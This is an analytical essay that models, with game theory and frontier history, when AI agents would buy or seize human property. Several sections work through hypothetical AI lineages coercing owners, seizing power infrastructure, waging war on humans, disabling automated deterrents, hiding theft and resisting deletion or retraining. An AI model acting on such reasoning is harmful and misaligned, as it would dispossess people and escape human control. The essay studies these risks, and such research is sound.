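In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 model assumes that colonies are free enough to follow different strategies, and that the colonization wave has lasted long enough for selection to make those strategies stable. It describes what happens if coordination fails, but does not estimate how likely that is.

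A tiny head start on Earth probably wouldn't decide an interstellar race. A craft that left half a day earlier at nearly the speed of light would be half a light-day ahead, about one three-thousandth of the distance to the nearest star. Better shielding or fewer breakdowns could easily matter more. A head start of a year or two would be harder to make up.

### Whether an early lead lasts

An early lead can disappear as others copy the leader, unless the leader first uses it to claim something permanent. Forethought imagines that the United States gets far ahead in technology and produces 90% of the world's output. Other countries catch up once technology reaches its limits. But if the United States has already claimed 90% of the resources in space, it keeps that share. This can happen even if the leader claims no more than a proportional share of the new resources.

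Birch's stolen power stations could work the same way. If lineages divide the solar system while Birch is ahead, Alder may never recover its share, even if it later learns everything Birch knows. A much later division would give Alder more time to catch up.

Forethought gives a reason to expect the gains from an early lead in AI to spread across countries. Even if American companies build the best AI, most of the world's factories, machines and workers are elsewhere. Those companies would compete to sell their AI's advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would use their own factories to build the first advanced robots. Those robots would then build more in Germany. The physical assets that people already own could therefore spread growth across many places, as long as AI firms had to trade for their use.

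A lineage that could seize the factories would escape that limit, but seizing them would give others a reason to attack it or refuse to trade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's article thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in building more intelligent AI could outgrow the world, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A lineage known to have seized factories would have more trouble avoiding attacks and embargoes than a nation that had only traded.

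War could make a lead permanent before anyone claimed the solar system. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers why twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. A lineage that doubled its size by seizing human factories might gain a large enough lead to disarm its rivals. Once the lineage was a thousand times larger than everything people owned, seizing all of their property would make it only 0.1% stronger, which could decide a war only between almost perfectly matched opponents.

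## What it costs to seize assets and what it costs to buy them

Suppose Birch wants a substation that its human owners would sell for 100. Seizing it would cost 5 in fighting and do damage worth 20. Birch would also run a 10% risk of a punishment costing 300, which is an expected cost of 30. Seizing the substation would therefore cost 55 in total, less than buying it. If the risk of punishment rose to 30%, seizing would cost 115 and buying would be cheaper. The two costs are equal at a risk of 25%.

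A fuller comparison includes what Birch loses if people stop dealing with it. If the owners also maintain Birch's cables and replacing them would cost 50, seizing costs 105 even at the lower risk. Buying also has costs beyond the price. If the sale takes six months and Birch loses 3 a month while it waits, the purchase costs 118.

Some owners, like the Kentucky family, won't sell at any price. Birch's alternative to seizure is then the next-best site, which might cost 140, including 40 for longer cables. A 30% risk of punishment no longer protects the owners, because seizure at that risk costs only 115. The risk would have to exceed 38% to deter Birch, so the people most attached to their property need the strongest legal protection.

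An agent deciding whether to steal adds up everything it would lose by doing so, so heavy punishment or lost trade (premise 4) can deter it even when fighting takes few resources and does little damage (premise 3).

### How the costs change as AI agents become more capable

The invented figures below show how the comparison could reverse.

| Cost to Birch | Less capable agents | More capable agents |
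|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 5 | 1 |
| Damage | 20 | 5 |
| Expected punishment | 90 | 30 |
| Lost trade | 50 | 10 |
| **Total cost of seizing** | **165** | **46** |
| Price | 100 | 150 |
| Delay | 18 | 40 |
| **Total cost of buying** | **118** | **190** |

AI agents would probably lose less by fighting humans as they grow more powerful. Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the stronger side's losses shrink as the gap in power grows, until it is like a person stepping on an anthill. The seized assets could also suffer less damage, since an agent that already runs a substation can take it by changing the passwords.

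Punishment is harder to predict. Police and auditors will have AI too, so the risk of getting caught could rise. But a punishment deters an agent only if it leaves the agent worse off than it would otherwise be. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI company can delete or retrain its systems at any time. An AI that already expects deletion has little more to fear if it is caught stealing.

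Buying becomes more expensive as AI agents bid up the price of scarce land. Waiting also puts a buyer further behind when competing lineages grow faster. Human sellers may need a month to talk to their families and a lawyer, which is a long delay if rivals double every month.

Greater ability can also protect owners by making an agent need their assets less. If Birch learns to lay the longer cables for 5 instead of 40, leaving reluctant owners alone costs it only 105.

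### Raiding and trading on the American frontier

Economists have used a similar comparison to explain how settlers acquired land in the United States. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models what happened when settlers and Native Americans claimed the same land. Each side could press its claim or give it up, and if both pressed, they could negotiate or fight. Fighting needs an explanation because a negotiated deal would spare both sides the costs of war.

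The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarises the argument that whether people raid or trade depends on the relative costs of each. If one side acquires better weapons, for example, it loses less by fighting, and disputes more often turn violent.

In their data, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short summary of the paper. The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

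Tierney links the change to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards they could lobby the federal government to send troops, which shifted most of the burden of war to taxpayers and soldiers. The economist P. J. Hill adds that fighting advanced the careers and budgets of full-time officers and military officials.

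AI lineages that prepare to fight each other could end up with something like a standing army. Birch would never buy a thousand security machines just to take one substation, but if it already keeps them to guard against Alder, sending ten to the substation costs very little. Rivalry among AI agents could therefore make human property cheaper to seize, even if none of them armed for that purpose.

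The treaty counts are imperfect evidence. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, so the lack of treaties after that date does not by itself show that raiding had replaced buying. The army also grew while settlers were moving west for other reasons, such as gold.

Newer evidence attributes more of the violence to the absence of government. *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026) uses records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Most deaths occurred in the Southwest and California between 1840 and 1870. Using mine discoveries as a sign of early settlement, Allen, Anderson and Diao found that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts. Violent deaths ceased when state institutions arrived. Fewer people died when the tribe had a strong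 hierarchy and military strength.

These findings partly conflict with the story about the army, but deaths and lost land are different outcomes. A government can stop settlers from killing people and still take the land itself. In a world of AI agents, a strong state would help human owners only if it also enforced their property rights.

### How a weak owner can deter a stronger taker

Owners don't have to be able to win a fight. They only need to make fighting less profitable than buying. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied this problem with models in which each side divides its resources between production and force. In a simple contest of this kind, a taker that spends *f* on force against an owner who spends *d* on defence wins with probability

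*kf* / (*kf* + *d*)

where *k* is how effective each unit of the taker's spending is compared with the owner's.

Suppose the substation is worth 144 to Birch, so buying it for 100 yields a profit of 44. The owners have spent 64 on defence, and Birch spends whatever amount on force would give it the highest expected profit. To keep the example simple, this spending is the only cost of seizure.

| Effectiveness of Birch's force (*k*) | Birch spends | Chance of winning | Expected profit from fighting |
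|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 33% | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 67% | 64 |
| 16 | 20 | 83% | 100 |

When the two sides are equally effective, Birch prefers to buy, and would still do so if the owners had spent only 29 on defence. When Birch's force is four times as effective, the owners would have to spend 115 to make buying the better choice, which is more than the price of the substation.

The poorer side in a conflict can sometimes do better than its resources suggest, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. A rich side loses a lot of production when it diverts resources to fighting, so the poorer side often devotes a larger fraction of its resources to fighting. This extra effort helps only if more force raises the chance of winning gradually, and not if a small advantage in force is decisive.

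Owners could also deter a taker by threatening to wreck the asset. If Birch knew that the owners would destroy three-quarters of the substation's value before losing it, then however strong Birch was, it could gain at most 36 by seizing the substation, which is less than the 44 it gains by buying.

A threat to destroy assets if AIs seize them is hard to make believable, because owners who have already lost gain nothing by destroying what is left. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources AIs want if AIs took over. But a capable AI might disable the system first, and some assets, such as rivers and ore bodies, are hard to destroy.

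### Sales under threat

Birch can use the threat of seizure without carrying it out. In the first example, seizing the substation costs 55, so Birch would pay up to 55 to buy it instead. The owners would accept almost any payment if the alternative were losing the substation for nothing. The two sides might agree on 30, which leaves both better off than a seizure would but gives the owners 70 less than a free sale.

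Birch also gains by making the threat worse. If it spends 5 to park machines along the fence and this lowers the cost of seizure from 55 to 35, the most it would pay falls by 20. Birch can therefore save more than it spent on the machines, even if it never uses them.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model how settlers combined coercion with payment to acquire Indigenous land. They object that earlier game theory gave settlers only two options, free exchange and total war. In their model, settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settlement that drives away wild game or spreads disease. The Indigenous people then choose how much to resist. Next, the settlers offer to pay for the land. If the Indigenous people refuse, war follows, and either side may win.

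The settlers use violence to pay less for the land, even when they get it without a war. They use more violence when resisting would do the Indigenous people more harm, and when the Indigenous people have a closer connection to the land. Indigenous people who depend more on the settlers' economy value the payment more, so the settlers are more likely to make an offer they will accept. This dependence makes war less likely, but it doesn't make the exchange more voluntary.

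When outside activists make resistance easier, settlers in the model use less violence and pay more. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo give the example of the veterans who joined protesters against the Dakota Access Pipeline at Standing Rock. Free lawyers and security for human landowners could have the same effect on AI buyers, if courts and resistance still posed a risk to those buyers.

Some historical evidence supports this account. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, analysed American treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. If so, counting treaties as trade and battles as raids makes land transfers in the early period look more voluntary than they were.

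Observers could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. A land registry might show that Birch had paid for every site, even if Birch had used its machines to threaten the owners into accepting a lower price. Birch would still grow faster than Alder, which paid the full price, so selection could favour threats even if nobody recorded a seizure.

Competition among buyers could help, because an owner threatened by Birch might sell to Alder instead. Native Americans mostly lacked this option, since American law barred private settlers and foreign powers from making competing offers. But Alder would pay the full price only if it could protect the substation from Birch after the sale.

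### Future trade as a reason not to steal

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between humans and AIs could make peace more profitable than seizure. They start from current law, under which AI systems are property and cannot own anything or enforce a contract. A company will want to delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. The system will want to prevent this, and will expect the police and perhaps the army to side with the company.

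Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If each leaves the other alone, both get a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. The numbers are arbitrary, but Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers have an advantage over defenders.

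Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent them from attacking humans. Any gain to the AIs would be a loss to humans, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring the right. Salib and Goldstein also show that small changes to the payoffs can make it impossible for any such right to prevent an attack.

One proposal is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, for instance, and take the buyer to court if the buyer didn't pay. Courts could enforce many small deals like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left after a successful attack.

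If each deal gives both sides 3, then after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade then becomes the better choice. They cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

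Conflict is still possible in the model. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing, but it would have got 1,000 by attacking too. Contracts therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which peace depends on each side trusting the other. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, just over 10% is enough.

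Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. But discounting can also cap the total value of trade. If an agent values each deal 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 to it, so attacking remains more attractive.

In an expansion race, fast growth is a reason to discount future gains heavily. A lineage that doubles every year can turn one unit today into two next year. If each deal is worth 3, the lineage needs about 1,150 deals a year to make trade worth more than a gain of 5,000 now. If it doubles every month, it needs about 14,000 deals a year. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals, so these numbers may be easy to reach. But the required value of trade rises with the speed of the race unless the deals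 also grow in value.

The model also treats all AIs as one player. If Birch robs one family, it may still be able to trade with everyone else. The loss of trade is serious only if other people, or other AI agents that fear the precedent, also refuse to deal with Birch.

### If human labour loses its value

Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans had nothing left to trade, the best strategy for AIs would again be to seize their resources. Humans could still sell those resources, but they could sell each one only once, so the trade would end when the AIs had bought what they wanted.

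People might keep working for AIs even if AIs were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers so it could use the chips for more valuable work.

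But whether an AI does better to buy or seize depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips can employ them without using up what it wants most. Because people do need energy, an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

The second case seems more likely during a race to build heavy industry, if energy limits growth as strongly as *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates. A shortage of chips may then protect human workers only early on.

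### Why bargains fail when power shifts

War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why the two sides sometimes fail to reach it. Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to humans and AIs.

One reason humans and AIs might fail to reach a deal is that they may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The AIs think they have an 80% chance of winning, so they won't accept less than 70. Humans think the odds are even, so they won't accept less than 40. Those demands add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

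A bargain can fail even with perfect information, because the stronger side cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose humans and AIs dispute assets worth 1,000, of which 100 is this year's income and 900 is all later income. War would cost each side 100. The AIs would have a 30% chance of winning today and a 90% chance next year.

If humans fight now, they can expect 600, which is 700 minus the cost of war. If they wait, they can keep this year's 100, but next year the AIs could expect 710 from a war over the remaining 900. The AIs will accept no less than 710, so humans would get at most 190. Waiting is therefore worth at most 290 to humans, and they fight now.

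Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 650 and the AIs 350. The AIs might sincerely promise today to keep it, but next year they could get more by breaking it. Humans would have reason to believe the promise only if something stopped the AIs from taking back what they had given.

Ordinary sales have the same weakness, because Birch bears the full price only if the sellers can keep what it pays them. If Birch pays 100 for the substation now and can empty the sellers' bank account in five years, it may end up with both the substation and the money.

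Goldstein expects AI power to shift quickly, because capabilities grow with more data and computing power and sometimes jump unexpectedly. He therefore suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. In the example, a cap that kept the AIs' chance of victory at 30% would remove humans' reason to attack early. Competition makes a cap harder to maintain, because Alder would have to trust that Birch was not secretly improving.

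Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid much of this problem, because both sides gain from trade and have a reason to keep it going. Their model requires that trade have no foreseeable end. If both sides expect human labour to be worthless in ten years, humans have reason to doubt that AIs will honour contracts after that, and may want to act while they are still strong.

### What humans would keep in a settlement

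A successful negotiation could still leave humans much worse off than they are today. Suppose humans own assets worth 100, the AIs have a 95% chance of winning a war for them, and the war would cost each side 2. The AIs would accept any deal that gave them at least 93, and humans would accept any deal that left them at least 3. A deal would therefore leave humans with between 3 and 7, and it would be rational for them to sign it.

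A wider gap in power lowers both figures. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 99% and each side's losses from war fall to 0.5, humans keep between 0.5 and 1.5. The settlement prevents a war, but its terms depend on what each side could get by fighting. Humans' present ownership affects those terms only if it helps them fight or gives the AIs another reason to hold back.

Economic growth could make up for some of the loss, but only if the settlement lasted while the AIs grew stronger, and that shift in power would make the settlement hard to keep.

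The bargaining model also treats humanity as a single party. In practice, a government might negotiate for its citizens, or a few large owners might negotiate for themselves. An AI lineage could then avoid conflict by paying the people who could hurt it most, and take land from people who could do it little harm.

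## Whether respect for weak owners can be evolutionarily stable

Many animals leave each other's territory alone, although they have no courts, contracts or police. If AI agents followed a similar convention, people might keep their land without having to deter every taker separately. In the simple game biologists use to study such conventions, whether one lasts depends mostly on what an intruder risks by fighting.

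In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth *V* to each. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove only displays, and it retreats if the other animal attacks. The loser of a fight is injured, which lowers its payoff by *C*. When two Hawks or two Doves meet, each is equally likely to get the resource. The table gives the average payoff to the animal in each row, with the result for *V* = 10 and *C* = 90.

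| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −40 | *V* = 10 |
| Dove | 0 | *V*/2 = 5 |

If *V* is greater than *C*, Hawks take over, because fighting yields more than retreating even against another Hawk. If *V* is less than *C*, the population settles into a mixture in which animals fight with probability *V*/*C*, which is one in nine with these figures.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) added a difference between the two animals, such as which one found the prize first. An animal can then follow the Bourgeois strategy of fighting as the owner and retreating as the intruder. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, and each averages 5 if it is the owner half the time. A lone Hawk among them gets 10 as an owner but −40 as an intruder, an average of −15. A lone Dove averages 2.5. Bourgeois is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy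 (ESS), meaning that once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can do better. In this game it is an ESS whenever *V* is less than *C*.

In this version of the game, the owner is no stronger than the intruder and values the prize no more. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any difference between real animals would be unrelated to both strength and the value of the prize, but they wanted to show that a convention could settle disputes even when neither side was stronger.

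*Ownership and trade from evolutionary games* (Yee, 2003) describes an experiment that suggests some animals follow such a convention. Male swallowtail butterflies occupy hilltops and wait there for females. The biologist Larry Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping the other in a dark room. After a couple of weeks, each male chased away every visitor, and the visitors left without much resistance. When Gilbert released both males on the same day, they fought for many minutes and seriously injured each other. He never published the study, because a virus killed his butterflies before he finished.

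### Why owners keep the prize and intruders retreat

The reverse convention, which biologists call anti-Bourgeois or paradoxical, is an ESS in the simple game under the same condition as Bourgeois. If owners always retreat and intruders always fight, nobody gets hurt and each animal again averages 5, while a lone Hawk again averages −15.

Yet it is extremely rare for residents to give way systematically. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which they do, a social spider and a captive fish called the goldeye. A spider driven from its web may run into a neighbour's web. The neighbour then leaves and runs into another spider's web, which can set off a chain of moves.

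The rarity of the reverse convention matters for AI agents because a theory that cannot explain why animals settle on respect for owners gives little reason to expect AI agents to do so. Yee points to what animals lose by constantly moving home. Another explanation is that animals are sometimes unsure who the owner is. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* models intruders that sometimes believe they are owners, as might happen when the real owner is temporarily away. These mistakes make Bourgeois stable under a wider range of conditions. When animals meet repeatedly, mistakes also let respect evolve in cases where it would otherwise require owners to be more likely to win fights. But they don't completely explain why the reverse convention is so rare.

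Unlike the first territorial animals, AI agents would enter a world where people already respect ownership, and they would learn from what people have written about it. Whether respect for human property could arise therefore matters less than whether it would last once AI agents were much stronger than the owners.

### When the owner cannot win a fight

The condition that *V* be less than *C* assumes an even fight. If the intruder wins with probability *p*, it can expect to gain

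*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*

by attacking an owner who fights back. With the same prize of 10 and the same injury of 90, the result changes as follows.

| Intruder's chance of winning | Expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|
| 50% | −40 |
| 80% | −10 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | +9 |

An intruder that is almost certain to win can expect to gain by attacking, even if the harm from losing is nine times the value of the prize. In general, attacking is worthwhile when the intruder's chance of winning, *p*, is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the harm from losing. To deter an intruder with a 99% chance of winning, that harm would have to exceed 99 times the value of the prize, or 990 in this example.

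At 80%, however, Birch would win four fights out of five and still lose on average by attacking, because the fifth fight would be so damaging. A human owner who can occasionally do great harm is therefore much safer than one who can never do any. Parker and Rubenstein make a related point in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, that either convention can be stable only if what an animal does when it fights is damaging enough.

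They add that when everyone follows the convention, animals normally don't show how they would fight. The same could happen between people and AI agents. If nobody attacked a power station for thirty years, its owners might not notice that they had lost the ability to defend it.

The harm from losing can also include punishment by a court or by other AI agents. Without such punishment, the convention protects human owners only while they can do serious damage themselves.

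### Intruders with nothing to lose

The convention has a problem whether or not owners are weak. The simple game treats *V* and *C* as fixed numbers, but the biologist Alan Grafen, in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987), points out that both depend on what the rest of the population does.

If everyone respects ownership, a territory is worth more, because whoever wins it will probably keep it for a long time. An animal without a territory also has less to lose by fighting for one. Its loss from a failed fight is the number of offspring it could have expected if it had retreated, minus the number it can expect after losing. If only territory owners breed and nobody ever challenges them, an animal that retreats can expect almost no offspring, so even dying in a fight reduces its expected offspring very little.

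Suppose an owner can expect 10 young over the rest of its life. An intruder that retreats can expect only 0.1, because empty territories are rare. If losing a fight means death, the intruder does better by attacking whenever its chance of winning is above 1%. If empty territories were common and the intruder could expect 6 young by waiting, its chance of winning would have to be above 60% for attacking to be better.

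Grafen calls this the desperado effect. The better a population respects owners, the less those without territory have to lose by fighting, so respect undermines itself. It does so under three conditions:

1. Territories last for some time.
2. Reproduction requires a territory.
3. Vacant territories are rare.

An intruder that will leave no offspring if it retreats should fight even if it expects to lose. A display of strength therefore does little to deter such an intruder, so the owner has to win actual fights to keep its territory.

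The speckled wood butterfly violates all three conditions. Males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may disappear within two hours while new ones appear elsewhere, and some mating probably happens away from the patches. Male lions can respect each other's claim to a female because each dispute concerns only one of the many females a lion may mate with. Grafen concludes that Bourgeois can be an ESS only in fights whose outcome is not very important to the animals.

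A convention that protects only unimportant things would not protect human owners of the assets that affect growth most. Birch might respect people's claims to parking spaces and gardens but attack them over a grid connection that its lineage needed this year.

Differences other than ownership can also produce desperados. If adult animals always yielded to larger ones, the smallest adult would lose every dispute for the rest of its life. Grafen calls a difference divisive if respecting it leaves some individuals losing every dispute from some point in their lives onward. Giving way to younger animals is divisive, because an old animal can never become young again. Giving way to older animals is not, because a young animal that survives will one day be old and would risk that future by fighting.

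### Which AI agents would be desperate

An AI agent that owns nothing could fit Grafen's description, but only if lacking property also keeps it from multiplying. Many agents could run on rented servers, and the second condition fails if a lineage can earn enough to rent more of them, because it can then grow without owning anything. The third condition also fails if companies keep building new data centres or if lineages can claim unowned resources in space.

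Agents that start with nothing would find ownership acceptable if they could become owners themselves. If a new agent can earn money, save it and eventually buy its own hardware, it can reach ownership by staying out of trouble, much as a person can reach old age. Current law prevents this because AI systems cannot own property. A Malthusian economy would also prevent it, because agents would have nothing left to save.

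Cheap copying could create very many desperate agents. Grafen expects the total harm from fighting in a population to be roughly proportional to the number of animals without territory. If a firm made a million copies of an agent and could find work for only half of them, the other half would have little reason to respect anyone's property unless their training had made them care about people.

An AI lineage that owns a lot, such as Birch, is not a desperado. It could lose its data centres in a conflict, so it benefits from a rule that stops others from attacking them. But Birch doesn't need to be desperate to take a farm from a family that cannot defend itself. With a 99% chance of winning, it gains 9 by attacking in the earlier example, however rich it is. Giving AI agents property would therefore make them less reckless, but it would not make weak owners harder to rob.

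AI agents might also adopt a narrower rule, under which an AI may take from humans but not from other AIs. Humans would then lose every dispute with an AI, and unlike young animals that lose to older ones, they could never grow into the winning group. The rule would be divisive, and by Grafen's reasoning people would have little reason to obey it. They might fight for their land even with a slim chance of keeping it.

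That would not necessarily stop the AI agents. The taker gains 9 even if the owner fights back, and the full 10 if the owner gives up. A divisive rule breaks down when its victims can do enough damage to make it unprofitable. If they can't, their refusal to accept the rule affects how many people get hurt but doesn't end the rule.

### How respect for owners can survive among rivals

Grafen's argument does not cover what happens after desperate animals start fighting. Kokko and colleagues built a model in which fighting changes the population. Territory owners' offspring become "floaters", animals without a territory. A floater can wait for an owner to die and take its territory, or challenge an owner. The loser of a fight may die.

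The more often floaters fight, the more of them die. The survivors then face less competition for vacancies, so waiting becomes a better choice. This can stop aggression among floaters from rising to constant fighting. Fewer floaters also means fewer challenges, which makes a territory worth more and gives owners a stronger reason to defend it. Population changes can therefore make owners bold and intruders cautious even when both are equally strong.

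Kokko and colleagues started from a population in which everyone always fights, and ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, injury risks and rates of meeting owners. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 cases, and constant fighting continued in 398. The reverse convention evolved in only 10, which largely explains why it is so rare in nature. In those 10 cases, owners died from causes other than fighting at 44 times the rate of floaters on average. The counts depend on the ranges used for the random draws, so 592 in 1,000 is not the chance that respect would evolve in any real population.

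Constant fighting persisted when floaters died quickly, owners lived long and floaters rarely came across territories. Much the same conditions produce Grafen's desperados. For an AI lineage seeking land, a site coming up for sale is the equivalent of an owner's death. If families and pension funds held most good sites for decades, a lineage that needed land soon would do badly by waiting.

The feedback that produces caution might also be weaker among AI agents. Floaters in the model become less numerous because fights kill them, but an AI agent that loses a fight can often be restored from a backup the next day. It loses hardware and time, but unless defeat also reduces what its lineage owns, fighting does little to lower the number of agents waiting for land.

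In the model, floaters respected ownership somewhat more when animals differed in strength. In one example with equally strong animals, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters. Kokko and colleagues then made half the animals strong at birth and had strong animals win every fight against weak ones. Challenges fell to about 23%, because strong animals had won territories and kept them. In the end, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters.

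This result is less reassuring for human owners than it first appears. Owners in that population are safer because the strong have already taken most of the territories. If AI agents are like the strong animals, a similar process could end with AI owners respecting each other's land after the weak human owners have lost theirs. Grafen distinguishes respect for ownership, where an intruder retreats because somebody owns the land, from respect for owners, where it retreats because that particular owner is dangerous.

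It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an animal respects owners or is looking for a weak one. An animal looking for a weak owner may approach many territories, leave as soon as the residents appear, and then fight one of them in earnest. An observer would record many retreats and a single attack, although, as Grafen notes, all of them are part of one plan for getting a territory. AI agents that tested a thousand sites and withdrew from each could likewise look law-abiding until they found one that nobody could defend.

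### Unequal holdings and trade

Retaliation offers another way for respect to evolve. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (Hare, Reeve and Blossey, 2016) distinguishes possession from ownership. An animal possesses whatever it holds, but it owns something only if others respect its possession. By this definition, a family's title deed would not amount to ownership among AI agents that ignored it.

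*Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* uses a variant of a tug-of-war game to study a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation. Both sides are equally good at fighting, but one may hold more than the other. The strategy is stable when their holdings are fairly similar, but not when the ratio between them is high enough.

Inequality could weaken retaliation. Suppose Birch owns 100 and takes 50 from a town. If the town takes 50 back, Birch gains nothing. But if Birch owned only 10 and could hide what it stole, the town could take back at most 10, and Birch would still be 40 ahead.

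AI lineages would probably start with very little while humans held nearly everything, so retaliation might protect human property least when that property is most valuable to a growing lineage. Letting AI agents acquire property would reduce the inequality, which gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant them property rights. But the model assumes that both sides fight equally well. Once AI agents were far stronger than people, even similar holdings would not make retaliation effective.

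Yee adds a strategy called Trader to the Hawk–Dove game and shows that trade can make respect for owners more stable. Traders defend what they own and respect what others own, but they sell to another Trader who values the property more. Suppose a plot is worth 120 to one party and 80 to the other, each is equally likely to own it, and Traders sell at 100. Without trade, respect for owners is stable only when a fight costs each side more than 50. With trade, it is stable when a fight costs each side more than 30, because an agent that attacks also misses profitable deals.

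Between 30 and 50, constant fighting is stable too, so whether trade or fighting lasts depends on which one nearly everyone already does. AI agents that entered a working market would therefore be more likely to remain peaceful than agents that entered a lawless one. Yee notes that laws can encourage trade by adding penalties to the cost of fighting.

These figures again assume an even fight. Suppose Birch values a family's plot at 120 and can buy it for 100, a gain of 20. If Birch had a 50% chance of winning a fight, buying would be better only if the fight cost it more than 40. With a 99% chance, the fight would have to cost it more than about 99.

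Yee also finds that respect for owners is stable as long as an agent has some chance of being an owner, however small. This seems to contradict Grafen, who expects agents with the smallest chance to fight hardest. The results differ because Yee holds the loss from fighting fixed, whatever an agent's chance of ownership. If an agent with poor prospects has less to lose, that loss shrinks along with its chance of ever owning anything, and respect can fail. Which result applies to AI agents depends on whether a defeated agent loses something it would otherwise have kept.

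### What people do in the laboratory

People quite readily come to respect owners when they play a game of this kind. In *Being Bourgeois. the Emergence of Private Property in the Lab*, pairs of people played a version of Hawk–Dove over thirty periods. Players got the first claim to the money by random assignment in one treatment, through a treasure hunt in another, and by working at a task in a third. Most players followed the Bourgeois strategy in all three treatments, so it apparently made little difference whether the owner had done anything to deserve the claim.

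In a fourth group, nobody owned the money. At the start of every period, the experimenters randomly labeled one player in each pair red and the other blue, which gave the players an arbitrary difference they could use to avoid conflict. The players as a group earned about the same in all four treatments, but inequality between them was much lower when someone owned the money.

The experiment supports the idea that people can use ownership to settle disputes without police. But Hawk–Dove gives both players the same strength, so the experiment didn't test whether people would respect an owner who was almost certain to lose a fight. It also lasted only thirty periods and had no lineages that grew or shrank according to what their members won.

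### What carries over to agents that reason

Whether attacking or retreating is better depends only on the payoffs, so the same analysis applies to AI agents and butterflies. But an agent that can reason has more options than "always fight" and "always respect the owner", and some of the additional options are worse for weak owners.

The most obvious alternative to universal respect is to respect strong owners and attack weak ones. Suppose nine owners in ten are AI agents with an even chance of defeating an intruder, and the tenth is a human with a 1% chance. An intruder that attacks everyone loses 35.1 per encounter on average, so universal respect easily survives against universal aggression. An intruder that attacks only the human owners avoids dangerous opponents and gains 0.9 per encounter on average, so it outgrows agents that respect everybody.

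A simple rule of respecting every owner therefore protects weak owners better than a precise rule that depends on each owner's strength. If AI agents couldn't tell who owned a site, or if estimating an owner's strength took too much effort, they would do best to leave every occupied site alone. Better information would remove that protection. An agent that can look up who owns a substation, who insures it and how quickly the police respond can estimate its odds of taking that particular substation.

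Reasoning agents can also consider whether an owner would fight. In the original game, a Bourgeois owner attacked by a determined intruder of equal strength can expect a payoff of −40 from fighting and 0 from retreating. An animal may fight anyway because its ancestors did. But Birch could send a machine that was visibly unable to turn back, and a human owner who calculated the payoffs would give up the site. People often defend their homes even when retreating would leave them better off, and an intruder that knows this has more reason to stay away.

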